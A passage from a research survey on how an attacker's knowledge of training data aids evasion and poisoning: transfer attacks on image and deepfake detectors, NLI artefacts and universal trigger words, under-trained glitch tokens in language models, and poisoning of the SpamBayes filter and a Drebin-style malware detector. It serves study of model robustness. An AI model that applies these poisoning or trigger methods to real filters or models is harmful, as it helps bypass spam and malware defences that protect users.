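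"DUMB" refers to dataset source, model architecture and class balance, each of which can match or differ between surrogate and target, giving eight cases. Alecci and colleagues trained 24 models for each task, covering two sources, three architectures and four levels of balance. They used every model as a surrogate against every model for the same task, with seven attacks. They also added six simple image edits, such as blurring, for about 13,000 tests in total.

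A mismatch in architecture weakened the attacks most. Attacks generally worked better in the four cases where the attacker's and target's models had the same architecture, even though in two of those cases their images came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, the attacks often did worse than simple edits such as covering part of the picture with a black square.

Alecci and colleagues also analyzed the image source separately, comparing attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. For cats and dogs the success rates were nearly the same, while for men and women the Google-trained targets were easier to fool. The direction can therefore matter, but the surrogate and target had different sources in both cases, so the comparison doesn't measure how much less successful an attacker is when using a different source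 from the target's. The Google-trained models were also less accurate at telling men from women before any attack, which may be why they were easier to fool. The researchers removed duplicates within each set, but Bing and Google can return the same picture, so the sets may have overlapped.

Class balance had a clearer effect. When only 20% of a target's training pictures showed men, attacks that disguised a man as a woman worked whatever the balance of the surrogate's data, but disguising a woman as a man was extremely hard. This is probably because a model trained mostly on women tends to predict "woman", so a small change to a picture of a man is enough to fool it. Knowing the proportion of each class in the training data therefore helps an attacker even without any of the examples. It may be particularly useful in tasks like malware detection, where malicious examples are often the minority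 and the attacker wants them to pass as the majority.

The framework's labels need careful reading in later work. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied the framework to five programs that detect artificially altered faces. Their strongest attack succeeded 89.8% of the time between different detectors and 66.7% in the corresponding "cross-dataset" case. But they had trained all the detectors on one collection, FaceForensics++, and took only the attacked pictures from another, so surrogate and target shared their training data in both cases. The 23-point drop shows how the attack fares on unfamiliar pictures.

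### Matched pairs of deepfake detectors

To isolate the effect of training data, researchers need pairs of models that differ only in that data. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, built 60 detectors by combining six backbones (standard networks on which developers build a classifier), two kinds of pre-training and five training sets. The pre-training, an earlier round of training on another task, was either ImageNet classification or face recognition. Four of the training sets each contained one type of fake, such as swapped faces or wholly synthetic ones, and the fifth contained all four.

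They altered 2,000 fakes to pass as authentic, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps, and used each detector as a surrogate to attack every other. To measure the effect of training data, they held the backbones and pre-training of the surrogate and target fixed, compared pairs that had the same training data with pairs that didn't, and averaged the differences. They measured the effects of the other properties in the same way.

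The effect of each shared factor depended on the attack. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several methods, sharing a backbone made the largest difference, raising success by 22.3 percentage points. The other attack looks for alterations that still work after small random rotations, shifts and added noise. Under that attack, shared pre-training added 21.3 points and shared training data added 19.0. One possible reason is that alterations that survive these disturbances rely less on the surrogate's irregularities and more on patterns that both models learned from their data. The 19-point increase is large, since this attack's average success rate over all pairs was 19.5%.

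Mamede and colleagues also estimated how well an attacker could do without the target's backbone or its complete set of fakes. For each picture, they took the best result across both attacks and all the remaining surrogates, and 64.5% of the fakes passed. Each result was the best of 60 or 80 altered versions of the picture, depending on the target. An attacker who can't see the target's answers wouldn't know which version to send, so 64.5% is an upper limit for this collection of surrogates.

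Pre-training is a form of shared training data that researchers easily overlook. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, studied classifiers for eye photographs, chest X-rays and tissue samples. Training the surrogate on different medical images from the target's weakened attacks considerably, and more so if the architectures also differed. But attacks transferred much better when both models were pre-trained on ImageNet, even between different architectures. Pre-training helped the attacker more when it improved the classifiers' accuracy more.

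The models in Alecci and colleagues' study were also fine-tuned from standard networks that had already been trained on other pictures. Two such models with the same architecture often start from the same published parameters, so part of the apparent effect of architecture may come from those parameters, which were learned from the same data.

In one defence, knowledge of the data mattered more than knowledge of the model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes classifiers trained on an augmented dataset, to which the defender had added altered examples. Attackers received different combinations of the architecture, the training objective and the augmented data. Without the augmented data, no attack pushed accuracy below 82.5%, even when the attacker knew the architecture or the objective. With it, accuracy fell as low as 53.1%. The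 secret was how the defender had modified the data, which an attacker cannot learn by downloading the original dataset.

How the target used its data can also matter. In federated learning, many participants jointly train a model without pooling their data, so a dishonest participant already has part of the training set. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023), the attacker trained a surrogate on data from several dishonest participants. Attacks transferred better when the attacker kept each participant's data separate and trained the surrogate in the same federated way as the target than when the attacker pooled the same data.

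### Attacks between models with no labels in common

The attacker's training data can differ so much from the target's that the two models don't have the same classes. Forcing the target to give a particular wrong answer is then difficult, because the attacker's surrogate model has no class for that answer. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues get round this by using a proxy, which is a class in the surrogate that corresponds to the desired answer in the target.

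The attacker finds proxies by sending the target unaltered pictures from each of the surrogate's classes. A target that has no "lizard" class still assigns lizard pictures one of its own labels, often "snake". To make the target label a picture "snake", the attacker then alters the picture so that the surrogate labels it "lizard".

Inkawhich and colleagues tested this by grouping ImageNet classes into 30 broad categories and training the surrogates on 15 of them and the targets on the other 15. In one split, many of the surrogates' categories were related to the targets', such as house cats and big cats. A second, harder split put all the dogs on the surrogates' side and all the cats on the targets' side. They also used ImageNet surrogates to attack models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. The table shows some of the results, averaged over several targets, with pixel changes limited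 to 16 brightness steps.

| Test | Desired answer | Proxy | Any wrong answer | Desired answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related categories | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Related categories | Snake | Lizard | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Related categories | Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| Less related categories | Large vehicle | Train | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| Less related categories | Fungus | Fruit | 51.7% | 5.6% |
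| ImageNet to Places365 | Campsite | Mountain tent | 88.9% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet to Places365 | Hot spring | Geyser | 83.7% | 6.6% |

These figures come from an attack on the surrogates' intermediate layers. With the small-vehicle proxy, that attack produced the desired "large vehicle" label 65.3% of the time, while an attack on the final output did so only 6.2% of the time. The final layer separates the surrogate's own classes, which the target doesn't use, but the earlier layers respond to patterns that occur in both sets of pictures. The lightweight attack with 1,000 images used a surrogate's first layer for a similar reason.

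Knowing the target's training data would still help this attacker a little. The pairings of proxies and answers depended mainly on the two datasets and hardly changed when the target had a different architecture, so an attacker with the target's data could find them on their own model without querying the target. Most pairings were also easy to guess, so someone who knew only the target's list of classes could find many of them.

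The results somewhat overstate how well the attack works. Inkawhich and colleagues tested the pairs with the strongest associations, and even some of those almost never produced the desired answer. The tests with broad categories took all their pictures from ImageNet, so surrogate and target may have learned the same artefacts of that collection even though they shared no images or labels. The Places365 test avoids this, but eight of the 20 answers tried were classes that ImageNet also has, such as shoe shops. The two Places365 pairs in the table use none of those eight.

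### Separating the examples from their source

An attacker "without the training data" may lack the target's exact examples, any examples from the same source, or enough examples of any kind. Only Richards and colleagues varied in several steps how many exact examples the attacker and target shared, while keeping the source and total number of examples the same. Their cleanest comparison is between pairs of models that shared all their classes, because the percentage of shared images then equals the data overlap. Mamede and colleagues controlled better for architecture and pre-training, but every pair of their detectors had either the same training set or different types of fakes. The 19 points therefore combine the benefit of having the exact pictures with the benefit of knowing which types of fakes the target had seen. PDFrate's attackers likewise lost both the original files and any others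 from the same source when they switched to the substitute collection.

An experiment that separated these effects would need at least four surrogate models with the target's design. The first would learn from the target's own examples, the second from an equal number of new examples from the same source, and the third from an equal number from elsewhere. Comparing the first two would show how much having the exact examples helps the attacker, and comparing the second and third would show how much having the same source helps. The fourth would learn from a much larger collection from elsewhere, to test whether quantity can make up for a poor match. All four would need the same classes, the same pre-training and new random starting weights, and researchers would need to repeat the test with many targets to average out chance differences between training runs.

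## Language models whose errors were predicted from their training text

In the image experiments, attackers used training data to build a surrogate and computed the attack on it. Text allows a shorter route because words are easy to count. Someone with the dataset can look for patterns that predict the labels, work out which inputs break those patterns, and list likely errors before training or querying any model. The font count in PDFrate's training files would have allowed such a forecast, but researchers noticed it only after the attack. For language models, researchers have predicted errors this way and then tested the predictions.

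### Answering with half of the question

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two widely used datasets for it are SNLI and the later MNLI, which covers more kinds of text. For both, online workers read a sentence, such as the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field", and wrote three more. Given the first sentence, one had to be definitely true (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). A classifier reads a pair of sentences and picks one of the three labels.

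The second sentence alone should be of little use, because whether it follows depends on the first. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that never saw the first sentence. It still labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the pairs in MNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a parallel study in which such classifiers beat that baseline on six of ten inference datasets.

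The clues came from the workers' habits. The quickest way to write a false sentence was to add "nobody" or "no", or to have someone sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For true sentences, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral ones, they added a reason or purpose, which made the sentences longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample answer for the dog caption was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI.

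### Pointwise mutual information

Gururangan and colleagues found the telltale words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly a word is associated with a label:

PMI(word, class) = log₂ [*p*(word, class) / (*p*(word) × *p*(class))].

The fraction compares how often the word and the class occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 pairs, 1,000 in each class, and "nobody" occurs in 60 of them, 57 of which are contradictions. If the word were unrelated to the label, about 20 of the 60 would be contradictions. The ratio is 57/20 = 2.85, so the score is log₂ 2.85, or about 1.5 bits. A word unrelated to the label scores 0. With three equal classes, a word that occurs in only one class gets the highest possible score, log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

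A word that occurs once in the whole dataset also gets that maximum, although a model could hardly learn anything from it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count, which favours words that are both informative and reasonably common. In the example, "nobody" would have 157 contradictions out of 360 occurrences, and its score would drop to 0.4 bits. In a dataset 100 times as large with the same proportions, it would have 5,800 out of 6,300 and a score of almost 1.5 bits.

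Even so, none of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so the classifier's 67% accuracy must have come from many small clues.

Models that read both sentences seemed to depend on these clues too. Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair easy if the classifier that saw only one of the sentences had labelled it correctly, and hard if it hadn't. Three of the best models of the time scored 92% to 93% on SNLI's easy pairs but only 69% to 73% on the hard ones. This gap suggests that the models used the clues but doesn't prove it, because a pair may also be easy for legitimate reasons, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. A more direct test is to insert a telltale word and see whether the model's answer changes.

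### Trigger words

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) ran that test in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, but started from the models rather than the dataset. They searched for single words that would cause the most errors when placed in front of the second sentence. They began with a neutral word, "the", and used the models' gradients to estimate which replacements would push the answers furthest towards a chosen wrong label. They then tested the 40 most promising candidates. They had white-box access to two SNLI models, ESIM and DA, and held back a third, DA-ELMo, to test whether the words transferred.

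The table shows how many entailment pairs the models still labelled correctly. Wallace and colleagues picked the last three words from those with the highest PMI for contradiction, rather than through the search, and tried them on DA.

| Word added | How the attackers found it | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| nobody | Gradient search | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
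| never | Gradient search | 0.50% | 1.07% | 0.15% |
| championship | Gradient search | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| no | Word counts | – | 2.26% | – |
| tv | Word counts | – | 1.45% | – |
| naked | Word counts | – | 3.77% | – |

Anyone with a copy of SNLI could therefore have brought DA's accuracy on these pairs below 4% by counting words. Full access to the model's parameters lowered it by less than four more percentage points. The two methods also largely agreed on the words. "Nobody" had the highest PMI for contradiction in SNLI, and all ten listed triggers for contradiction were in the top 3% by PMI.

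Some of the errors are debatable, because adding "no" or "nobody" to the front of a sentence can change its meaning. But "tv" hardly changes the meaning, and it worked better as an attack than "no". Adding an odd word to the front also doesn't seem to be enough by itself. DA still classified 64% to 71% of contradiction pairs correctly with each of the five most damaging words for those pairs, including "joyously" and "talented".

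Word counts were a much poorer guide on SQuAD, a dataset in which a model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. For "who" questions, a computed string of words around a name the attackers chose made one model answer with that name 48.3% of the time. The figure was 25.5% for the best of 20 strings assembled from high-PMI words and 13.8% for the name alone. For "when" questions, the high-PMI words added only half a percentage point to what the inserted date achieved alone. Picking a phrase out of a paragraph apparently depends on more than a single telltale word, which can be enough to decide between three labels.

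Even on SNLI, the trigger search found no word that reliably made a model answer "entailment". Wallace and colleagues suspected that the models predicted entailment when the two sentences shared words. A fixed trigger can't make the sentences in every pair more alike, so it can't exploit that pattern.

### Three shortcuts and a test built to break them

Another group had already tested for this habit. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, reasoned that a model trained on MNLI could get away with three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before:

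- **Lexical overlap:** answer "entailment" if every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** answer "entailment" if the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** answer "entailment" if the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

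They then counted how often each shortcut gives the right answer in MNLI's training data. The lexical overlap shortcut was right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261, the subsequence shortcut was right in 1,274 and wrong in 72, and the constituent shortcut was right in 1,004 and wrong in 58. Even the exceptions were weak evidence against the shortcuts. In 133 of the 261 cases where lexical overlap was wrong, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could keep the shortcut and learn a separate rule about negation.

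To test the prediction, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS by writing 30 sentence templates and generating 1,000 pairs from each. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. All four models were trained on MNLI. The last three columns show their accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut fails. Guessing would score 50% on these pairs.

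| Model | MNLI test | Lexical overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The same models were right 93% to 100% of the time when the shortcuts gave the correct answer. People found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors didn't follow the shortcuts. Online workers scored 75% on entailment pairs and 77% on non-entailment pairs.

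One model, DA, was too simple to handle such sentences because it ignores word order, so it treats "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor" as the same. McCoy and colleagues blamed the other models' errors mostly on the training data. They added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, and retrained the models. BERT and ESIM then scored 100% on new pairs from the same templates, and SPINN scored at least 90%. The fix worked less well on sentence types left out of the added data. For example, BERT still labelled every passive sentence wrongly when its training data included passives with only one of the two answers.

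This forecast did not require a full copy of the training data. McCoy and colleagues expect any natural language inference dataset written by online workers to favour the same shortcuts. If so, an attacker would only need to know how the developers had collected the data.

### Common and rare tasks

A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in internet text. This text has no labels to count, but some tasks and phrases occur in it far more often than others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would do better on a common task than on an equally simple rare one, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They expected the likelihood of the input to matter too, but less.

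Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Someone who can undo one shift can undo all 25 by the same method. In C4, a public collection of web text, shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common than the rest. A shift of 1 is the obvious example for explaining the cipher, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

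GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded at least half of the test sentences with each of these three shifts and less than 3% with any other. Other tasks showed the same pattern:

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a shift of 1 | 82% | Undo a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
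| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

Sorting numbers served as a check because mentions of ascending and descending order appear about equally often in C4, while mentions of alphabetical order appear about 150 times as often as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. As predicted, GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, scoring 82% and 80%.

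The second prediction is less obvious, because a coded message has exactly one correct solution however unusual it is. McCoy and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule:

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output).

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common that answer is as text. For a model that has mastered the cipher, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second doesn't matter. If a model has only partly learned the cipher, a common wrong answer can win. One coded sentence, for example, ends in "a bridge of their owl". If "owl" fits the code five times as well as "own" but "own" is 1,000 times as common in that place, the model will favour "own" by 200 to 1. GPT-4 did write "own" here. When the researchers changed one word in each sentence to an unlikely one with similar spelling, both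 GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 restored the likely word more often than they gave the correct one. The theory predicted which mistake the models would make as well as how often they would make one.

GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences written in a shift cipher with a shift of 13, but only 13% of sentences in which the researchers had replaced some words with improbable ones and shuffled the order. As expected, the probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with the same cipher, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones.

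McCoy and colleagues didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they used C4 instead. C4 was enough to identify the three shifts GPT-4 could handle, but not to rank them. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's training data contain a different mix of documents. An outsider with similar public text can apparently make only rough forecasts of this kind.

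### Retests on reasoning models

Since the GPT-4 tests, developers have trained models to work through a problem in steps before answering, which shrank most of the gaps the researchers had found between common and rare versions of tasks. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same team repeated part of the study with OpenAI's first such model, o1-preview. It did about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones, but the difference returned when the tasks were harder, such as when all the words to sort began with the letter *i*. Joining second letters instead of first letters barely changed its accuracy (99.9% against 100%), but the rare version took far more intermediate steps. Accuracy still depended heavily on how likely the answer was. On the cipher, it ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

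Later studies used other models and tests, so they only partly answer the same question. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o got at most 36% of ordinary texts exactly right with a shift of 12, and four open models got none. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) includes Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, and is as simple as a shift cipher but rarer in training text. The reasoning model o4-mini did much better on Atbash than GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a dedicated reasoning model, did better still, so training a model to reason step by step isn't the only remedy. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, often decoded names wrongly with two of its ciphers. Names are harder to guess from context than ordinary words, so this result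 fits the prediction about unlikely answers, although the benchmark wasn't designed to test it.

Better instructions also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method for writing task instructions automatically, and its gains on the shift cipher were largest for the uncommon shifts. The models apparently had some of the necessary ability but didn't use it when simply asked. Many current systems can also write and run a short program, which can undo a shift of 12 as easily as one of 13. McCoy and colleagues suggested this as a possible cure.

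### Models with open training data

For a few models, researchers can count how often terms appear in the actual training data instead of using C4 as a stand-in. One example is OLMo, a family of language models whose developers published the training text, Dolma. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) tested whether OLMo and other models could expand the abbreviations that doctors use. The researchers estimated how often each abbreviation occurs together with its meaning in training text. These estimates correlated with accuracy at 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model. Larger models did better on rare terms.

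In the same study, an abbreviation's frequency in real hospital notes had almost no relation to its frequency in Dolma (a correlation of 0.15). Some abbreviations that doctors write constantly must therefore be rare in the training data. Such counts can identify these abbreviations, which are the ones to check before using the model in a hospital.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact occurs in OLMo's training data, the more likely the model is to recall it, in every language tested. The relationship appeared early in training and grew stronger.

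Forecasts for whole benchmarks are less precise. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models of the same size trained on equal amounts of text from different collections. It measures how closely each collection's word frequencies match those of a test, in bits per word, where a lower value means a closer match. As expected, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell as the match worsened, from 73.7% at 11.19 bits to 70.2% at 11.55 and 60.8% at 11.65. But the last two results are more than nine points apart despite a difference of only 0.1 bits, so something other than word frequency must also matter, such as the quality of the text.

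Someone who has a model's parameters but not its training data may still be able to estimate how often terms occur in that data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) trained a program to predict how often a term occurs in OLMo's training text from OLMo's internal representation of the term. The program also predicted term frequencies for another model without using any counts from that model's data.

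### Tokens that the model hardly ever saw

The clearest link between missing data and strange behaviour involves tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these pieces, which include common words and parts of words. Developers usually build its vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text. The model has a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and learns useful values for it when the token appears in training.

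Developers often build a tokenizer from a different sample of text than the one they train the model on. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's sample gets its own token, but if the training data lacks that string, the token's embedding stays close to meaningless. When asked to repeat such a token, the model may produce a different word or gibberish. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", from the vocabulary of GPT-2.

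Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for these under-trained tokens in a wide range of open models. Many training procedures shrink all parameters slightly at each step, so an embedding that is never used shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by this and similar signs, then asked each model to repeat the most suspicious 2%. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% even when the prompt made it the obvious continuation. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary was under-trained by this measure.

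Land and Bartolo used OLMo's published training data to check whether under-trained tokens are the ones that rarely occur in training. Their indicators of under-training closely matched how often each token occurred, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. Comparing models with similar vocabularies also supports this explanation. GPT-NeoX 20B, which was trained on the same data as its tokenizer, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, while OLMo, which uses almost the same tokenizer but different training data, had 178. StarCoder2's developers also published the data used to train the tokenizer of their program-code model, and Land and Bartolo traced several odd tokens to single documents. For example, the Swiss German word "Ostschwizertütsch" came from a file of solutions to a word game.

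These failures can carry over to closed models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a published tokenizer with several open models, so Land and Bartolo tried the tokens that had failed in those open models. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. The attack requires only the target's vocabulary and a surrogate model that shares it, not the target's parameters or training data. It stops working when the developer changes the tokenizer. Some suspicious tokens from Claude 2's vocabulary caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3.

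Newer models have the problem too. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of such tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In its own tests, 11.86% of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, failed. A token failed if the model could not repeat it, spell it or count its letters. A model may miscount the letters of a word it knows well, so this figure is not comparable with Land and Bartolo's 1%. One example of a failing token is "fortawesome", part of the name of an icon library, which a model took for a game about building forts. The model answered correctly when the token was written with a space, as "fort awesome".

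That example also suggests a repair, which is to replace each faulty token with smaller ones that spell the same text. Tang and colleagues did this without changing the model, and it fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average across ten models. In those cases, the model had evidently learned enough about the smaller tokens, and only the token for the whole string was faulty.

Researchers can sometimes find candidate faulty tokens without running the model. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) analysed only the final layer of parameters of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, and found a Chinese token that users already knew was faulty.

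### What ordinary testing would have found

All of these failures are visible in the models' answers. Finding the tokens that fail mostly doesn't require the training data, because a vocabulary is a finite list. Tang and colleagues tested every entry, up to 262,000 per model. Knowing which tokens to suspect still reduces the number of tests needed. When Land and Bartolo tested all 49,575 suitable tokens of an OLMo model, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 they had picked out beforehand. They chose the 993 using signs in the model's parameters. Those signs follow the training counts so closely that the counts should give a similar list.

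Counting words in SNLI turns up "nobody" without querying the model. Trial and error would also have found it, but testing 10,000 words on 100 pairs each takes a million queries, which are easy to run on one's own model but conspicuous on someone else's.

The shortcuts are harder to find by testing, because there is no finite list of sentence structures to try. The usual test also misses them, because developers generally set aside part of a dataset for testing, and that part has the same artefacts as the rest. This is how BERT could score 84% on MNLI and 0% on HANS pairs that merely swap subject and object. People can get around this by inventing difficult examples. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) is a dataset of pairs written to fool a model, and in its later rounds the strong model RoBERTa did little better than a version given only the second sentence. But this requires a model to try the examples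 on and many people to write them, and it doesn't explain why an example fools the model.

McCoy and colleagues make a related argument about large language models, which can attempt more tasks than anyone could test. Researchers who use tests designed for people will mostly find the weaknesses people have. Few would compare a cipher that shifts letters by 12 places with one that shifts them by 13 unless they had a reason to expect a difference.

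Predictions of a model's errors from its training data still need testing, because they are sometimes wrong in detail. If BERT had always used the overlap shortcut, it would have failed on every pair like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but it labelled 39% of them correctly.

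## Poisoning a filter when part of its training data is known

Poisoning attacks teach a model new mistakes, unlike evasion attacks, which exploit the ones it already makes. Many email filters retrain on incoming mail, so anyone who can send a message can supply a training example. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) used this to attack SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time.

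### How 100 messages change a word's score

SpamBayes scores each word *w* by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail:

*P*(*w*) = *H* × *S*(*w*) / [*H* × *S*(*w*) + *S* × *H*(*w*)].

*S* and *H* are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and *S*(*w*) and *H*(*w*) are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose there are 1,000 of each kind, and a company's name occurs in 5 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. The name's score is 5,000 / (5,000 + 50,000), or 0.09. A competitor then sends 100 junk messages containing the name, and the filter's owner correctly labels them as spam. The name now occurs in 105 of 1,100 spam messages, and its score rises to 105,000 / (105,000 + 55,000), or 0.66. The score of a word that started with the same counts but wasn't in the competitor's messages falls slightly, from 0.09 to 0.08.

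The filter combines up to 150 of the most informative word scores into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

The attacker doesn't need the training messages for any of this, but knowing how many there are would help them decide how many attack messages to send. If the filter were trained on ten times as much mail in the same proportions, the same 100 attack messages would raise the name's score only to 0.23.

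### Sending a dictionary or guessing a message

Nelson and colleagues tested two attacks. In both, the attacker could write the text of the messages but not their headers, and the owner labelled all of them as spam.

The dictionary attack is meant to make the filter useless. Each message contains a huge list of words, so that almost any legitimate message will later contain words with raised scores. The attacker needs to know only the victim's language. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages containing 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups were enough to make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did much less damage, because it lacked the slang and misspellings in real email. Knowing roughly how the victim's correspondents write therefore helped the attacker more than a longer list. The attack is less discreet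 than the number of messages suggests, because at 2% of the messages, the attack mail contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail combined.

The focused attack blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses words that the bid will contain and sends spam full of them. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 legitimate messages, with 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000. (They give the 300 as 16% of the inbox, but it is 6%.) An attacker who guessed 30% of a message's words changed the filter's classification of 12 of the 20 messages (60%). A well-informed attacker could keep the message out of the inbox 90% of the time. With only 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed, the attack succeeded 32% of the time. Partial guesses work because the spam scores of words in the attack rise far more than those of other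 words fall, as with the 0.66 and 0.08 above.

In SpamBayes, one word's score doesn't affect another's, so adding a word to the attack never weakens it. An attacker who knows nothing about the bid could in principle include every word. Knowing more about the bid mainly makes the attack shorter and harder to notice. In most other classifiers, features interact during training, so poor knowledge can make the attack fail.

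### StingRay

Suciu and colleagues designed their poisoning attack, StingRay, to change a classifier's answer for one input without affecting its answers for others. Suppose a malware writer wants a detector to classify one malicious app as harmless. The writer finds a harmless app that resembles it and adds a few of the malicious app's features, such as permissions or web addresses, without making the harmless app dangerous. The writer then repeats this with other harmless apps and different features. None of the altered apps looks much like malware, but a detector trained on all of them learns to treat the malicious app's features as normal in harmless apps.

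Before releasing these poisons, the attacker tests them on a surrogate model. The attacker discards any that individually has too strong an effect and adds the others to the surrogate's training data until the surrogate misclassifies the malicious app. If the surrogate performs noticeably worse overall by then, the attacker gives up.

The attack depends on others labelling the poisons as harmless. To test whether they would, Suciu and colleagues built altered Android apps and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals counted as harmless, 89% still counted as harmless.

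The target model was a copy of Drebin, an Android malware detector. It is a linear SVM, so it adds up a weight for each feature an app has, out of 545,333 possible features. Each poison copied ten features, and the attacker could add at most 425 poisons, or 0.5% of the training set. Successful attacks with full knowledge used 77 poisons on average. The table shows the results of 1,717 attacks for each kind of attacker. "Expected" is how often the attack worked on the surrogate. "Achieved" is how often it worked on the detector when the attacker released only poisons that had worked on the surrogate. The last column is how often it would have worked on the detector if the attacker had released all the poisons.

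| What the attacker has | Expected | Achieved | If all released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including all 85,148 training apps | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8,514 of the training apps | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| 8,514 other apps from the same source | 53% | 21% | 24% |
| 43,865 other apps from the same source | 36% | 29% | 39% |
| A different training algorithm | 42% | 33% | 42% |
| The right algorithm with the wrong settings | 38% | 35% | 48% |
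| 60% of the features | 77% | 12% | 13% |
| 20% of the features | 79% | 3% | 5% |

The attackers in the second and third rows had the same number of apps from the same source, but only one had apps from the detector's training set. Most of the image experiments did not isolate this difference. Having the exact examples added six percentage points, or three if the attacker released everything. Having about five times as many fresh apps added eight points, or 15 with everything released. For this detector, an attacker gained more from a larger collection of fresh apps than from a small part of the training set. The full training set was still the most useful, partly because training a linear SVM involves little randomness, so anyone with the data and settings can rebuild nearly the same detector.

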